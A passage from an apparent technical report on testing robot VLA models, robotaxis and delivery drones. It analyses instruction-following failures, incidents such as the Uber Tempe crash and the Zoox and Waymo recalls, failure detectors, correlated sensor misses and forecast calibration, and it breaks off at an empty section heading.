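Rewording the instructions lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, the second-smallest of the seven drops. This relatively small drop doesn't show that the models understood the instructions, because rewording leaves the task the same, and a model that ignored the instruction could carry on as before. To test whether a model understands its instructions, the tester has to change them so that the correct response changes too.

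Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the long tasks. They then kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success rates dropped to nearly zero, and the models tended to carry out the original task.

A model that ignores instructions in this way does the usual task for the scene. Its benchmark score then measures how well it performs that task, and an operator who asks for a different one can't rely on the model to do it.

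An arm that changes direction when the instruction changes doesn't necessarily understand the instruction either. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six VLAs and recorded where the gripper first closed, which is more informative than success or failure alone. Three of the VLAs went to the scene's usual target whatever the instruction. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, went to a memorised location, the place where the requested object had stood in training, even though the object was now elsewhere.

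When the experimenters kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, five models closed the gripper almost exclusively at the old location. Only π0.5 sometimes reached the requested object, in 42 of 200 attempts. Its internal attention, the weight it gives to each part of the image when processing the object's name, had shifted to the object's new location. This suggests that the model could locate the object even though the arm usually went elsewhere.

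To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of two routes inside the network. In the image route, the instruction first guides how the network reads the image. The direct route runs straight from instruction to action. By a stricter count, the unmodified model made 29 successful reaches. Blocking the image route cut this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64, because the direct route had been pulling the arm back to the memorised place. In the original scenes, the model reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised task success on moved objects from 16.6% to 40.8%.

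A tester therefore needs two trials for each object, one that changes the request in a fixed scene and one that moves the object while keeping the request the same. The tester should log where the gripper closes in each trial.

### Smoke and glare on public roads

Evidence from public roads is less controlled because nobody varies one condition at a time. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, which Amazon owns, encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, and no cones closed off the area. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed out under remote guidance, and first responders then put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

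Zoox recalled the software on all 105 vehicles and released an update on 15 July, which it described as enhancing the software's existing ability to detect smoke. The filing leaves the field for the cause blank and has no information on how much smoke the training data contained. The sensors may have been unable to make out the fire scene because its appearance had changed, or the situation may have been a rare one for which the software had no good response. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) suggests that the failure began when the software did not detect the smoke, which let the vehicle enter an area of low visibility.

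Smoke is hard for perception systems to handle because the right response depends on how much there is. Autoware does not treat smoke as an obstacle, which makes sense for a puff of exhaust but would be dangerous if a fire engine stood behind the smoke. Tests should therefore vary the density of the smoke and what it hides, and include scenes without cones.

In the equation above, Zoox's software update should lower the failure rate in smoke, while keeping vehicles away from active fires in the interim lowers the share of smoky situations. Zoox says this is the only event of its kind that it has experienced, but the filing doesn't give the number of smoky scenes the fleet has passed, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. It also gives no test results for the update.

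Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system. The driver remains responsible, so the system has to warn the driver when its cameras no longer provide a clear enough view. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, based on four reported crashes in reduced visibility. It upgraded the evaluation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency has to complete this analysis before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

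NHTSA's investigation (2026) centres on whether the degradation detection in Tesla's FSD notices poor visibility and alerts the driver in time to respond. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's findings on nine incidents, including one in which a pedestrian died. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update to the degradation detection would have affected three of the nine incidents.

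The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles and was still open in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The latest official step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July asking Tesla for more data. Electrek (2026) reports that one of the letter's 24 parts demands an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which relates to Tesla's decision to remove radar from its cars. The title doesn't establish what the document contains. The Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in Fairfield, California, on 13 October can't yet be added to the nine incidents. The driver reportedly told investigators he was asleep with FSD engaged, but they had not confirmed this, and nobody has shown that poor visibility played a part.

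Nine incidents show that the warning can fail, but calculating its miss rate would require knowing how often FSD met glare, dust or fog and how often it alerted the driver correctly. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labels may have led to under-reporting. In a controlled test, the key measurement is the time between the alert and the hazard. Exponent allows a human driver about four seconds at night, during which a car at 40 mph travels about 70 metres.

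### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Some detectors check for more than poor visibility by comparing the network's internal features for the current scene with features stored from earlier runs. They raise an alarm when the difference passes a threshold. They can raise a false alarm, which interrupts a run that would have succeeded, or miss a failure, which then happens without warning.

*SAFE* argues against treating every unfamiliar situation as a likely failure, because VLAs often succeed on tasks they have never seen. If they succeed on 30–60% of new tasks, a detector that perfectly recognised new tasks and raised an alarm on each one would be wrong 30–60% of the time. It would also miss the 10–20% of runs on familiar tasks that fail. The paper's detectors therefore learn from both successful and failed runs.

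Failure detectors also become less accurate in situations unlike their training data. In one of the paper's simulated set-ups, a standard measure of distance between features scored a failed run higher than a successful one 88% of the time on familiar tasks but only 53% on new ones, where guessing would achieve 50%. The learned SAFE detector fell only from 90% to 85%. The set-up held out one in four tasks for each of two robots, so the exact figures may depend on which tasks were held out.

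Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, require the alarm to come before the failure happens. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before things went wrong. A vision-language model picked that moment from the video, so the timing depends on that model's accuracy. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, VLA-TuG caught 39% of failures in time on entirely new skills, compared with 30% for a SAFE detector. On new tasks with a physical robot, the figures were 26% and 25%. An alarm that fired at random would average 20% at best, so the physical-robot result is only slightly better than chance.

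Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on both kinds of error. Their calibration method searches for a threshold that meets both a false-alarm target and an early-detection target, and certifies the detector only if it finds one. It found none in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. On familiar tasks, every certified detector met both targets. On new tasks, the false-alarm target was met in 40–86% of certified runs and the early-detection target in 57–90%, while rival calibrations met their false-alarm targets in at most 21% of runs. The mathematical guarantee assumes that new runs are statistically similar to the calibration runs, so it does not hold under distribution shift, which is when operators most want it.

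Whether an operator should believe an alarm depends heavily on how common failures are. Let π be the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and α the share of successes that do. Then

P(failure given an alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

With β = 60% and α = 20%, for example, an alarm is correct 75% of the time if half of all runs fail, but only 14% of the time if 5% fail, as in the unusual situations of the earlier example. At that example's overall failure rate of 0.060%, fewer than one alarm in 500 would be correct. A detector that works well in a laboratory where failures are common could therefore be unusable on a reliable fleet, unless its false-alarm rate is far lower.

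### What broader training data can repair

Fei and colleagues addressed the weakness directly by training OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful runs from varied scenes. As the table shows, its success rate rose by 37 percentage points with changed cameras, but by only 9 points, to 30%, with changed starting poses.

A plausible reason is that moving only the camera leaves the arm's correct movement unchanged, so extra examples can teach the network to take the same action for many different images. A new starting pose changes the correct movement, so a memorised path from the usual pose no longer fits. The 66% that MCF-Proto reached on changed starting poses supports this explanation, because the model expresses actions relative to what the robot currently observes instead of in coordinates fixed to the room. The 96.2% in *ΔWAM* confirms that models can handle such poses. For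 changes in starting pose, the design of the model seems to matter at least as much as the variety of the data.

In other shifts, a rare situation becomes common, and more examples of it can lower the failure rate. When the correct response has changed, more examples of the old response would reinforce the error, so the new data have to replace the old data or include a cue that distinguishes the two.

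More training data cannot restore information that the sensors never captured. Li and colleagues trained a model to generate the wrist camera's view from the obstructed main image, which raised success in obstructed scenes to 65%, compared with 57% for the best existing model. The same model reached 74% with the real wrist view. If glare hides a car in every camera image, the vehicle has to use another sensor, slow down or hand control to the driver.

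Retraining also makes the benchmark a weaker test of how a model handles unfamiliar situations. Fei and colleagues automatically generated extra training scenes with the same kinds of variation as the benchmark, so the retrained model had already seen similar camera changes. Its 92.8% score is good evidence of how it handles camera changes like those in its training set, but weaker evidence of how it handles anything else. To find out whether the model has learned to handle other changes, testers need to leave at least one kind of change out of the new training data and test on that.

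## Finding missed, lost and false objects

Unfamiliar conditions make perception errors more likely. To fix an error, an engineer has to know what kind it was. The perception system can miss an object, detect it but keep reclassifying it, lose track of it while it is still there, or report an object or surface that doesn't exist. The first three errors can all lead the planner to treat the road as clear, so an engineer can't tell them apart from the vehicle's movement alone.

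An investigator can tell missed, lost and false objects apart by comparing the video with the logs, starting with the raw sensor data. If the sensors recorded points or pixels on the object but no detection followed, the software missed it. If the software detected the object but kept changing its type, the classification is unstable. A track that ends while the object is still visible in the video is a lost track, and a track or surface that matches nothing in the video is false.

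### Objects that perception never detects

Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo's robotaxis hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions when it questioned Waymo in May 2024, and Waymo then told the agency about nine more.

The recall filing doesn't establish that these collisions were missed detections, though they look like it. In NHTSA's record of the recall, Waymo blames either how its software detected the object or how it responded to the detection, and gives no further cause. A car could also hit a closed gate that it had detected but expected to open.

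A chain is hard to detect partly because it has so little surface to reflect a lidar's beams. A car at 25 mph needs about 18 m to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s² after the half-second delay that He and Shi measured. At that distance, a lidar whose rows of beams are 0.2° apart has 6.3 cm between neighbouring rows, so a taut, level chain 2 cm thick has only about a one-in-three chance of being hit, ignoring the width of the beams. Even when some beams hit the chain, a filter may remove the resulting points as noise, or a network trained on cars and people may score them below its detection threshold.

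When a vehicle fails to react to an object and hits it, the log shows a steady speed and an unchanged trajectory until the inertial unit records a jolt. If the lidar recorded no points on the object and the camera image doesn't show it, the sensors couldn't detect it. If the sensor data show the object but the perception output doesn't include it, the perception software missed it. If the log lists the object as an obstacle and the planned trajectory still runs through it, the fault lies in planning.

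Testers can provoke the failure by hanging a light breakaway chain between two posts across a closed road and varying its thickness, height, sag and background. They should record the distance at which the vehicle's perception system first detects the chain and compare it with the stopping distance. They should also drive between the same posts with the chain removed, because software that stops for every pair of posts would pass the first test.

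Drones have the same problem with cables. In late 2026 an Amazon delivery drone hit a fibre-optic cable while climbing after a delivery in Michigan, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. A year earlier, another clipped an internet cable on lift-off in Waco, Texas, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Neither account establishes whether the drone detected the cable. Both drones were climbing, so tests for thin objects need to cover every direction the machine moves in.

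### Objects whose type keeps changing

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The table condenses a timeline of what the software recorded, taken from the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

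| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later types) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
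| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency |

Whenever the software changed the object's type, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and used a goal attached to the new type instead. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The woman was walking across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects that were either standing still or moving along the next lane.

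Radar estimated her speed when it first detected her, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software gave some tracking methods priority over others when it combined data from its sensors. It had no history for the new object that lidar detected and couldn't determine the object's velocity.

At the recorded speeds, the car was about 76 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and moderate braking of about 3 m/s² would have stopped it in time. When the software recognised the emergency, about 22 m remained. Stopping in that distance required braking at more than 8 m/s², but the software's limit was 7 m/s². The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

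Consistent classification would not necessarily have saved her. If the software had classified her as a bicycle throughout, it would still have predicted that she would follow the lane. The design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the software could predict a pedestrian's path from observed motion if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its type changes. It then ran the crash data through a version from September 2018 and reported that the software recognised a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is encouraging, but other changes in that version may have contributed to the result. Because the software classified her correctly so early, the simulation also provides little evidence of whether it can now handle a change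 of type.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's poor assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. As with Cruise's recall filing, a count based only on the stated cause would leave out the perception failure.

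An unstable classification can be recognised by a smooth series of positions in which the object's label changes and its predicted path jumps at each change. Some trackers also start a new track when the label changes, so analysts should join tracks by position before counting. A simple test is to take a recording of someone crossing a road, keep the positions and overwrite the labels with an alternating sequence. The system passes if the predicted path still follows the person's movement. On a test track, a dummy pushing a bicycle or carrying a large box can be used to measure how often the label changes.

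### Tracks that end too early

In Tempe the software tracked the woman until the crash, but software can also lose a person it has already detected. On 8 May 2025 in San Francisco, a person on an e-scooter hit a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell to the ground beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, but did not touch the rider. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a defect in which a Zoox vehicle that is stopped or moving at less than 0.5 m/s (about 1 mph) may stop detecting a person lying at certain places right beside it, and drive off.

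Zoox's explanation of the cause largely repeats this description, so the exact mechanism is not public. The sensors may stop detecting a person so close to the vehicle, as the Cruise car's did. Without new detections, the tracker eventually deletes the person's track. If it allows one second and detections normally arrive ten times a second, ten misses in a row are enough to delete the track. The problem is worse when the vehicle is stationary because its sensors' blind spots stay in the same place.

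Keeping tracks for longer will also make the vehicle wait for people who have already walked away. A safer rule would end the track of a person beside the vehicle only when the sensors confirm that the space is empty. If the sensors can't observe the space, the vehicle should treat the person as still there.

Zoox says the risk does not arise at higher speeds because a moving vehicle is very unlikely to lose track of a person, and because a separate system detects impacts and alerts the staff who guide vehicles remotely. But the event on 8 May also began with an impact, and the filing doesn't record whether that system detected it.

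In the log, the person's track ends close to the vehicle without moving away, followed by a command to drive. A manufacturer can search the logs of its whole fleet for this pattern by listing every person's track that ended within, say, two metres of a vehicle moving below 0.5 m/s, then checking the video to see whether the person had left. This search also finds cases where the vehicle lost track of someone but nobody was hurt.

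The corresponding test uses a dummy that starts upright and falls beside the vehicle, because a dummy already on the ground would not test whether the tracker keeps an existing track. Testers should repeat the fall at many positions around the vehicle, leave the dummy there for longer than the tracker's memory lasts, and then give the vehicle a reason to go, such as a green light. Zoox reports that it updated all 270 vehicles after testing in simulation and with physical vehicles, but gives no results.

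### Objects and surfaces that aren't there

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones cut power to their propellers in mid-air at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, because their software wrongly registered them as being on the ground. The first was at 217 feet and the second, four minutes later, was at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report.

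A software update led to a wrong altitude reading on Amazon's MK30 drones, according to published accounts. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, which reproduces the NTSB's record, gives an improper altitude indication from a recent update as the probable cause. DroneDJ (2025) quotes a similar statement that the NTSB gave to the New York Post. In that statement, the NTSB also said the drones had wrongly detected a touchdown.

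The role of rain is less certain. Bloomberg, citing NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's copy lists the weather as suitable for visual flight, but light rain can fall in such conditions. The final report should carry more weight than earlier documents, so rain is not an established cause of these crashes, though testers should still include it as a possible trigger.

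The claim that the MK30 lacked a backup sensor comes from three unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg. Amazon's previous drone had squat switches, two metal prongs that pushed in when it touched the ground. The three people said the MK30 didn't have these switches and that they might have prevented the crashes. The probable cause doesn't mention the switches. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate what the switches did.

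Raindrops, dust or exhaust can cause false readings by reflecting a laser pulse before it reaches the ground, and a shiny surface can cause them by sending the pulse back along a longer path. Amazon has acknowledged that dust at its Phoenix-area site could, in extremely rare cases, produce inaccurate altitude data. Software can also produce a false reading from good data, for example by choosing the wrong reflection.

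One sign of a false surface is recorded movement the machine could not have made. A drone descending at 5 m/s should lose half a metre between readings taken ten times a second. If its recorded altitude falls from 66 m to zero in one step while the accelerometer shows a steady descent, the altitude is wrong. The published accounts don't include the MK30s' altitude traces, which may have shown a slower error. On a road vehicle, the equivalent sign is hard braking for an object that appears suddenly at close range, has no match in the camera image and disappears a moment later.

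Testers can feed false ground readings into the flight software in simulation, at every height and for different lengths of time, and check whether the motors keep running. They can also spray water and blow dust in front of the real sensor to see whether it produces such readings. Since an update caused the Amazon failure, testers should also run each new version of the software on recordings from past wet and dusty flights before it flies.

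### Why 99% of frames can still mean failed encounters

A standard measure of detection is the share of objects that the software finds in individual frames across a large test set. This share barely changes when the software misses a rare kind of object. If 20 of 100,000 objects are chains, a detector that misses every chain loses only 0.02 percentage points. Detection scores also don't show whether a system remembers where an object was. In Tempe, the software would have scored well for detecting something at the woman's position, even though its predictions of her path were useless.

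Errors also persist from one frame to the next. The same person in the same pose and light will probably defeat the detector again a tenth of a second later. Suppose a vehicle encounters a pedestrian for five seconds, or 50 frames, and its detector misses 1% of frames overall. Suppose too that a gap of one second, or ten frames, is dangerous. Let *p* be the share of frames missed and *q* the probability that another miss follows a miss. A gap that has started lasts at least ten frames with probability *q*⁹, so the expected number of dangerous gaps per encounter is

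*pq*⁹ + 40*p*(1 − *q*)*q*⁹

The first term covers a gap already under way in the first frame, and the second covers the 40 later frames in which a full ten-frame gap could begin. The table shows the effect of raising *q* while *p* stays at 1%.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Encounters with any missed frame | Encounters with a gap of a second or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 39% | Practically none |
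| 50% | 23% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 90% | 6% | 1 in 50 |
| 100% (missed throughout) | 1% | 1 in 100 |

All four detectors would score 99% per frame. The one with independent errors misses at least one frame in far more encounters, but it is the safest because its gaps in detection are so short. Multiplying per-frame error rates together would make any of the four look safe, because it treats each frame as an independent chance to detect the person.

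The same reasoning applies to false readings, except that a single one may be enough to cause harm. Suppose one altitude reading in a million falsely shows the ground, and drones take ten readings a second on ten-minute flights. At nearly 6,000 packages a day, the figure Amazon gave Mint, the fleet would get about 36 false readings daily. Requiring ten such readings in a row before cutting power would remove almost all isolated errors, but a sensor that stays wet or a software fault could easily produce that many.

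A better test counts each encounter once. For every physical object, testers can record the distance at first detection, the longest gap in tracking, the number of times the object's assigned type changed, and whether the track still existed when the vehicle decided to move. The failure rate is the share of encounters that breach a limit on any of these measures. Ten thousand frames from 200 encounters should count as 200 samples, because counting them as 10,000 would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

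### When a second sensor helps

If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of encounters and their misses are independent, both miss the same object once in 10,000 encounters. But a shared condition can make both fail together. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in heavy rain, where each sensor misses 15% of objects, and each misses 0.26% in other weather. Both still miss about 1% overall. The chance that both miss is

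0.05 × 0.15² + 0.95 × 0.0026² ≈ 0.0011

or about once in 880 encounters, eleven times as often as the independent estimate. Nearly all of these double misses happen in the rain. The correlation between the two sensors' misses is only about 0.1, so even a weak link removes most of the expected benefit. Smoke and glare can create such links too.

Sensors can also fail together because they share software or bodywork. If a camera and a lidar feed one network that was trained without examples of chains, both may record a chain and the network may still not detect it. Sensors mounted on the same bodywork can share a blind spot beside the vehicle. Copies of the same sensor running the same software offer little protection against a software fault, as when the two Amazon drones failed within four minutes of each other. FLYING reports that another two MK30s hit the same crane in Arizona, one after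 the other, in October 2025. This may be another case of identical machines failing in the same way.

A second sensor is useful if it fails for different reasons than the first. A squat switch responds to contact, so dust in the air won't trigger it. According to Claims Journal, the older Amazon drone registered a landing when two of its three sensors indicated one. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have cut the power, which gives the unnamed people's claim some support, although nobody has published a test of it. But if mud or ice kept both switches pressed, the drone could register a landing even when the lidar correctly showed that it was still in the air.

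How the software combines the sensors' readings matters as much as the number of sensors. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses fewer objects but also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both detect one, it has fewer false alarms but misses more objects. A vehicle approaching a possible pedestrian should usually brake on one credible detection, while a drone should require independent confirmation before it stops its propellers in the air.

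In Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of safety. Uber later changed its radar's frequency and left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second braking delay and, according to the NTSB, reported no increase in false alarms at test speeds of up to 25 mph. That result may not hold at 45 mph, where the software has to act on objects farther away.

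To measure how much a second sensor contributes, testers should log each sensor's detections separately and count the encounters that each sensor missed and those that both missed. If the rate of double misses exceeds the product of the two sensors' individual miss rates, the sensors tend to miss the same encounters. The count has to include encounters in rain, in darkness and close to the vehicle, because sensors that appear to fail independently on a clear day may share most of their failures in those conditions.

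## Finding wrong predictions and wrong decisions

A vehicle can respond wrongly even when perception detects and tracks every object correctly. Its software may mispredict another road user's motion, or give one possible motion far too high a probability. The planner may fail to account for uncertainty in the outputs of other layers. It may also pick a bad option despite good information, because its scoring function or rules rank the options in the wrong order.

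Any of these errors can lead to the same swerve or late braking. An investigator can tell them apart if the log contains each forecast with its probability, and each option the planner rejected with its score.

| Failure pattern | What the log shows | Replay that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | No predicted path resembles what the other road user did | Add the missing path; the action improves |
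| Overconfident forecast | The actual path appears, with a very low probability | Correct only the probabilities; the action improves |
| Ignored uncertainty | Reported uncertainty rises, but the trajectory doesn't change | Raise the uncertainty further; the trajectory still doesn't change |
| Misranked options | The forecast is sound, but a safer option has a higher cost or breaks a rule | Correct only the cost or rule; the action improves |

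### A forecast that leaves out what happens

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo robotaxi approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later another Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

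Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles. According to the company, the software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move when the rearmost wheels are turned and the vehicle doesn't follow directly behind the truck. The cause field contains only "NR", for "not reported".

A forecast could be wrong here if it is based on the assumption that a vehicle travels in the direction it points, or that a towed vehicle swings back into line. Suppose the pickup was moving at 10 m/s with its body 20° off its direction of travel. A forecast that it would move in the direction it pointed would be nearly 7 m too far to one side after two seconds. That is about two lane widths, so the forecast could show a lane as clear when the pickup would still be in it.

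This kind of error repeats in the log. Each new forecast bends away from the pickup's track, which continues straight. A maker can search its fleet's logs for any vehicle that, for more than a second or two, moves in a different direction from the one it faces. The search will also find sliding or reversing cars and swaying trailers. On a test track, testers can tow a dummy vehicle at several angles and measure how far each forecast position is from the vehicle's actual later position.

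The two collisions count as two failures, but they are weak evidence of how common such tows are because both involved the same pickup. As with Amazon's two drones, two vehicles running identical software failed within minutes of each other. Warning nearby robotaxis after the first collision might have prevented the second.

### A forecast that is too confident

On 8 April 2025 in Las Vegas, a car slowly approached the path of an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. The robotaxi's software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped to let it pass, and the two collided. Carrier Management (2025) reports that nobody was hurt.

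NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), which covers 270 Zoox vehicles, describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction". It arises when a Zoox vehicle is travelling above 40 mph and another car creeps out of a driveway and then stops. The Zoox vehicle may predict that the car will pull out, plan its path accordingly, and be unable to respond in time when the car stays where it is.

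Zoox found through simulation and analysis that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. The filing gives no reason, but stopping distance is a plausible one. A vehicle that needs about 18 m to stop from 25 mph needs about 50 m from 45 mph, so the slower vehicle can correct a wrong forecast much later and still stop in time.

Too much confidence in a prediction can make a robotaxi swerve when it should brake. Suppose swerving causes 100 units of harm if the other car stops and none if it proceeds, while braking causes 5 units either way. If the other car proceeds with probability *p*, the expected harm from swerving is 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 5 only if *p* exceeds 95%.

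Now suppose that cars in this situation actually proceed 60% of the time.

| Forecast that the car will proceed | Cost of swerving according to the forecast | Action chosen | Actual average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | Brake | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | Brake | 5 |
| 98% | 2 | Swerve | 40 |

A forecast of 90% is badly wrong but harmless, because it is below the 95% threshold. At 98%, the planner chooses the swerve, and the average cost is eight times higher. All three forecasts give the highest probability to the same outcome, which occurs 60% of the time, so a test that scores only the most likely path would rate them equally.

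Testers need to measure calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 98% probability happen 98% of the time. To check this, testers group logged forecasts by their stated probability and count how often the predicted events happened in each group.

The analyst also has to group the forecasts by situation. Suppose the software forecasts a 98% chance that the other car will proceed in each of 1,000 encounters. In 990 ordinary encounters, the car proceeds 98.4% of the time, and in 10 encounters with creeping cars, it proceeds 60% of the time. Overall, cars proceed in 98.0% of encounters, so the software looks perfectly calibrated even though its forecasts for creeping cars are dangerously wrong.

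An error that large shows up quickly when the creeping cars are counted separately. Ten such encounters would include about four stops on average. If the 98% forecast were calibrated, fewer than a fifth of such groups of ten would include even one stop. Smaller errors take far more data to detect. In 200 encounters, a true rate of 98% gives about four stops and a rate of 95% about ten, and chance variation can make the two rates hard to tell apart.

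These counts have to come from ordinary traffic because, on a test track, the testers decide how often the other car stops. Track tests can show how the robotaxi reacts, but not whether its predicted probabilities are right.

Investigators also need to avoid hindsight. If cars in some situation proceed 97% of the time, swerving has the lower expected penalty under these settings, even though it will end badly in three encounters out of a hundred. An investigator who replays one of those three with the car's stop in the forecast will see the robotaxi brake, and may wrongly blame the forecaster. The corrected replay should use the measured frequency, 97%, instead of the actual outcome. If three such outcomes in a hundred are unacceptable, the penalties need to change.

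### Uncertainty that the planner ignores

A well-calibrated estimate helps only if the planner uses it. An early example comes from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system made by Comma AI. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) ran its software on a simulated stretch of highway with five other vehicles, varying the weather and the other drivers' behaviour.

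In one crash, low sun blinded the camera. The perception system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but its average estimate of that position moved well forward. The planner used the average without allowing enough for the uncertainty, and the vehicle accelerated into the car.

Norden and colleagues point out that neither layer had failed catastrophically and that testing either one alone couldn't reveal the problem. Perception would pass its own test because it reported its uncertainty, and the planner would pass because its path was safe for the position it received.

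A run counted as a failure if a vehicle came within 0.1 seconds of a collision, so the failures include some near misses. This happened in about one in 10,000 ten-second runs, or once every 1,250 miles at the vehicles' average speed. That rate doesn't carry over to real roads, because the simulator had no radar, which most cars with OpenPilot used, and the tests left out the system that disengages OpenPilot when the driver looks away. The software is also from 2019. Ma and colleagues described the same gap between perception and planning in their 2026 survey, so the mechanism is still relevant.

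Testers can check for this fault where the two layers connect. They give the planner the same scene twice, with the estimated distance to the car ahead averaging 50 m, but with a standard deviation of 2 m in the first run and 15 m in the second. A planner that allows for two standard deviations should act as if the car were 46 m away in the first run and 20 m away in the second. If both runs produce the same trajectory, the planner is not using the uncertainty. Testers should also do a run that moves the average forward, as the glare did.

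### When braking is the wrong choice

A planner that plans for the worst case whenever it is uncertain will often brake unnecessarily. The earlier calculation gave braking a fixed penalty of 5, but a motorcycle close behind makes braking more dangerous. If the penalty rises to 30, swerving has the lower expected penalty once the chance that the other car proceeds exceeds 70%. A planner that accounts only for the road ahead would still use the 95% threshold.

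Two Zoox test vehicles with safety drivers braked too hard in April 2024, according to NHTSA's published chronology for recall 25E019. In Las Vegas, one braked for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake rear-ended it. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind the other vehicle and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle.

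The events are covered by the same recall but fit different patterns. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) describes the first condition as a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the Zoox vehicle's light has just turned green. Zoox called the response overcautious, which suggests that the software overestimated the danger or underestimated the drawbacks of braking. The San Francisco event began with a wrong prediction. Even if the prediction had been correct, hard braking would have been a doubtful response, because slowing down brings a motorcycle approaching from behind closer.

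Zoox's chronology describes two collisions, but NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) reports four to which the vehicles had contributed. NHTSA staff examined the hard braking that Zoox's software had commanded, using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. All four collisions involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. One of the four didn't meet the criteria for a mandatory crash report.

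Even a count of four is too low, because needless hard braking usually harms nobody if the road behind is empty. A better method is to replay every hard-braking event in the logs in a closed-loop simulation without the braking, and count the braking as needless if no collision or near miss follows. That count doesn't depend on whether a motorcycle happened to be behind the vehicle. Zoox told NHTSA that, in its preliminary view, neither issue was a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was slight. Rarity is a reasonable argument that the risk is low, but needless braking is still a wrong decision.

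### Options ranked in the wrong order

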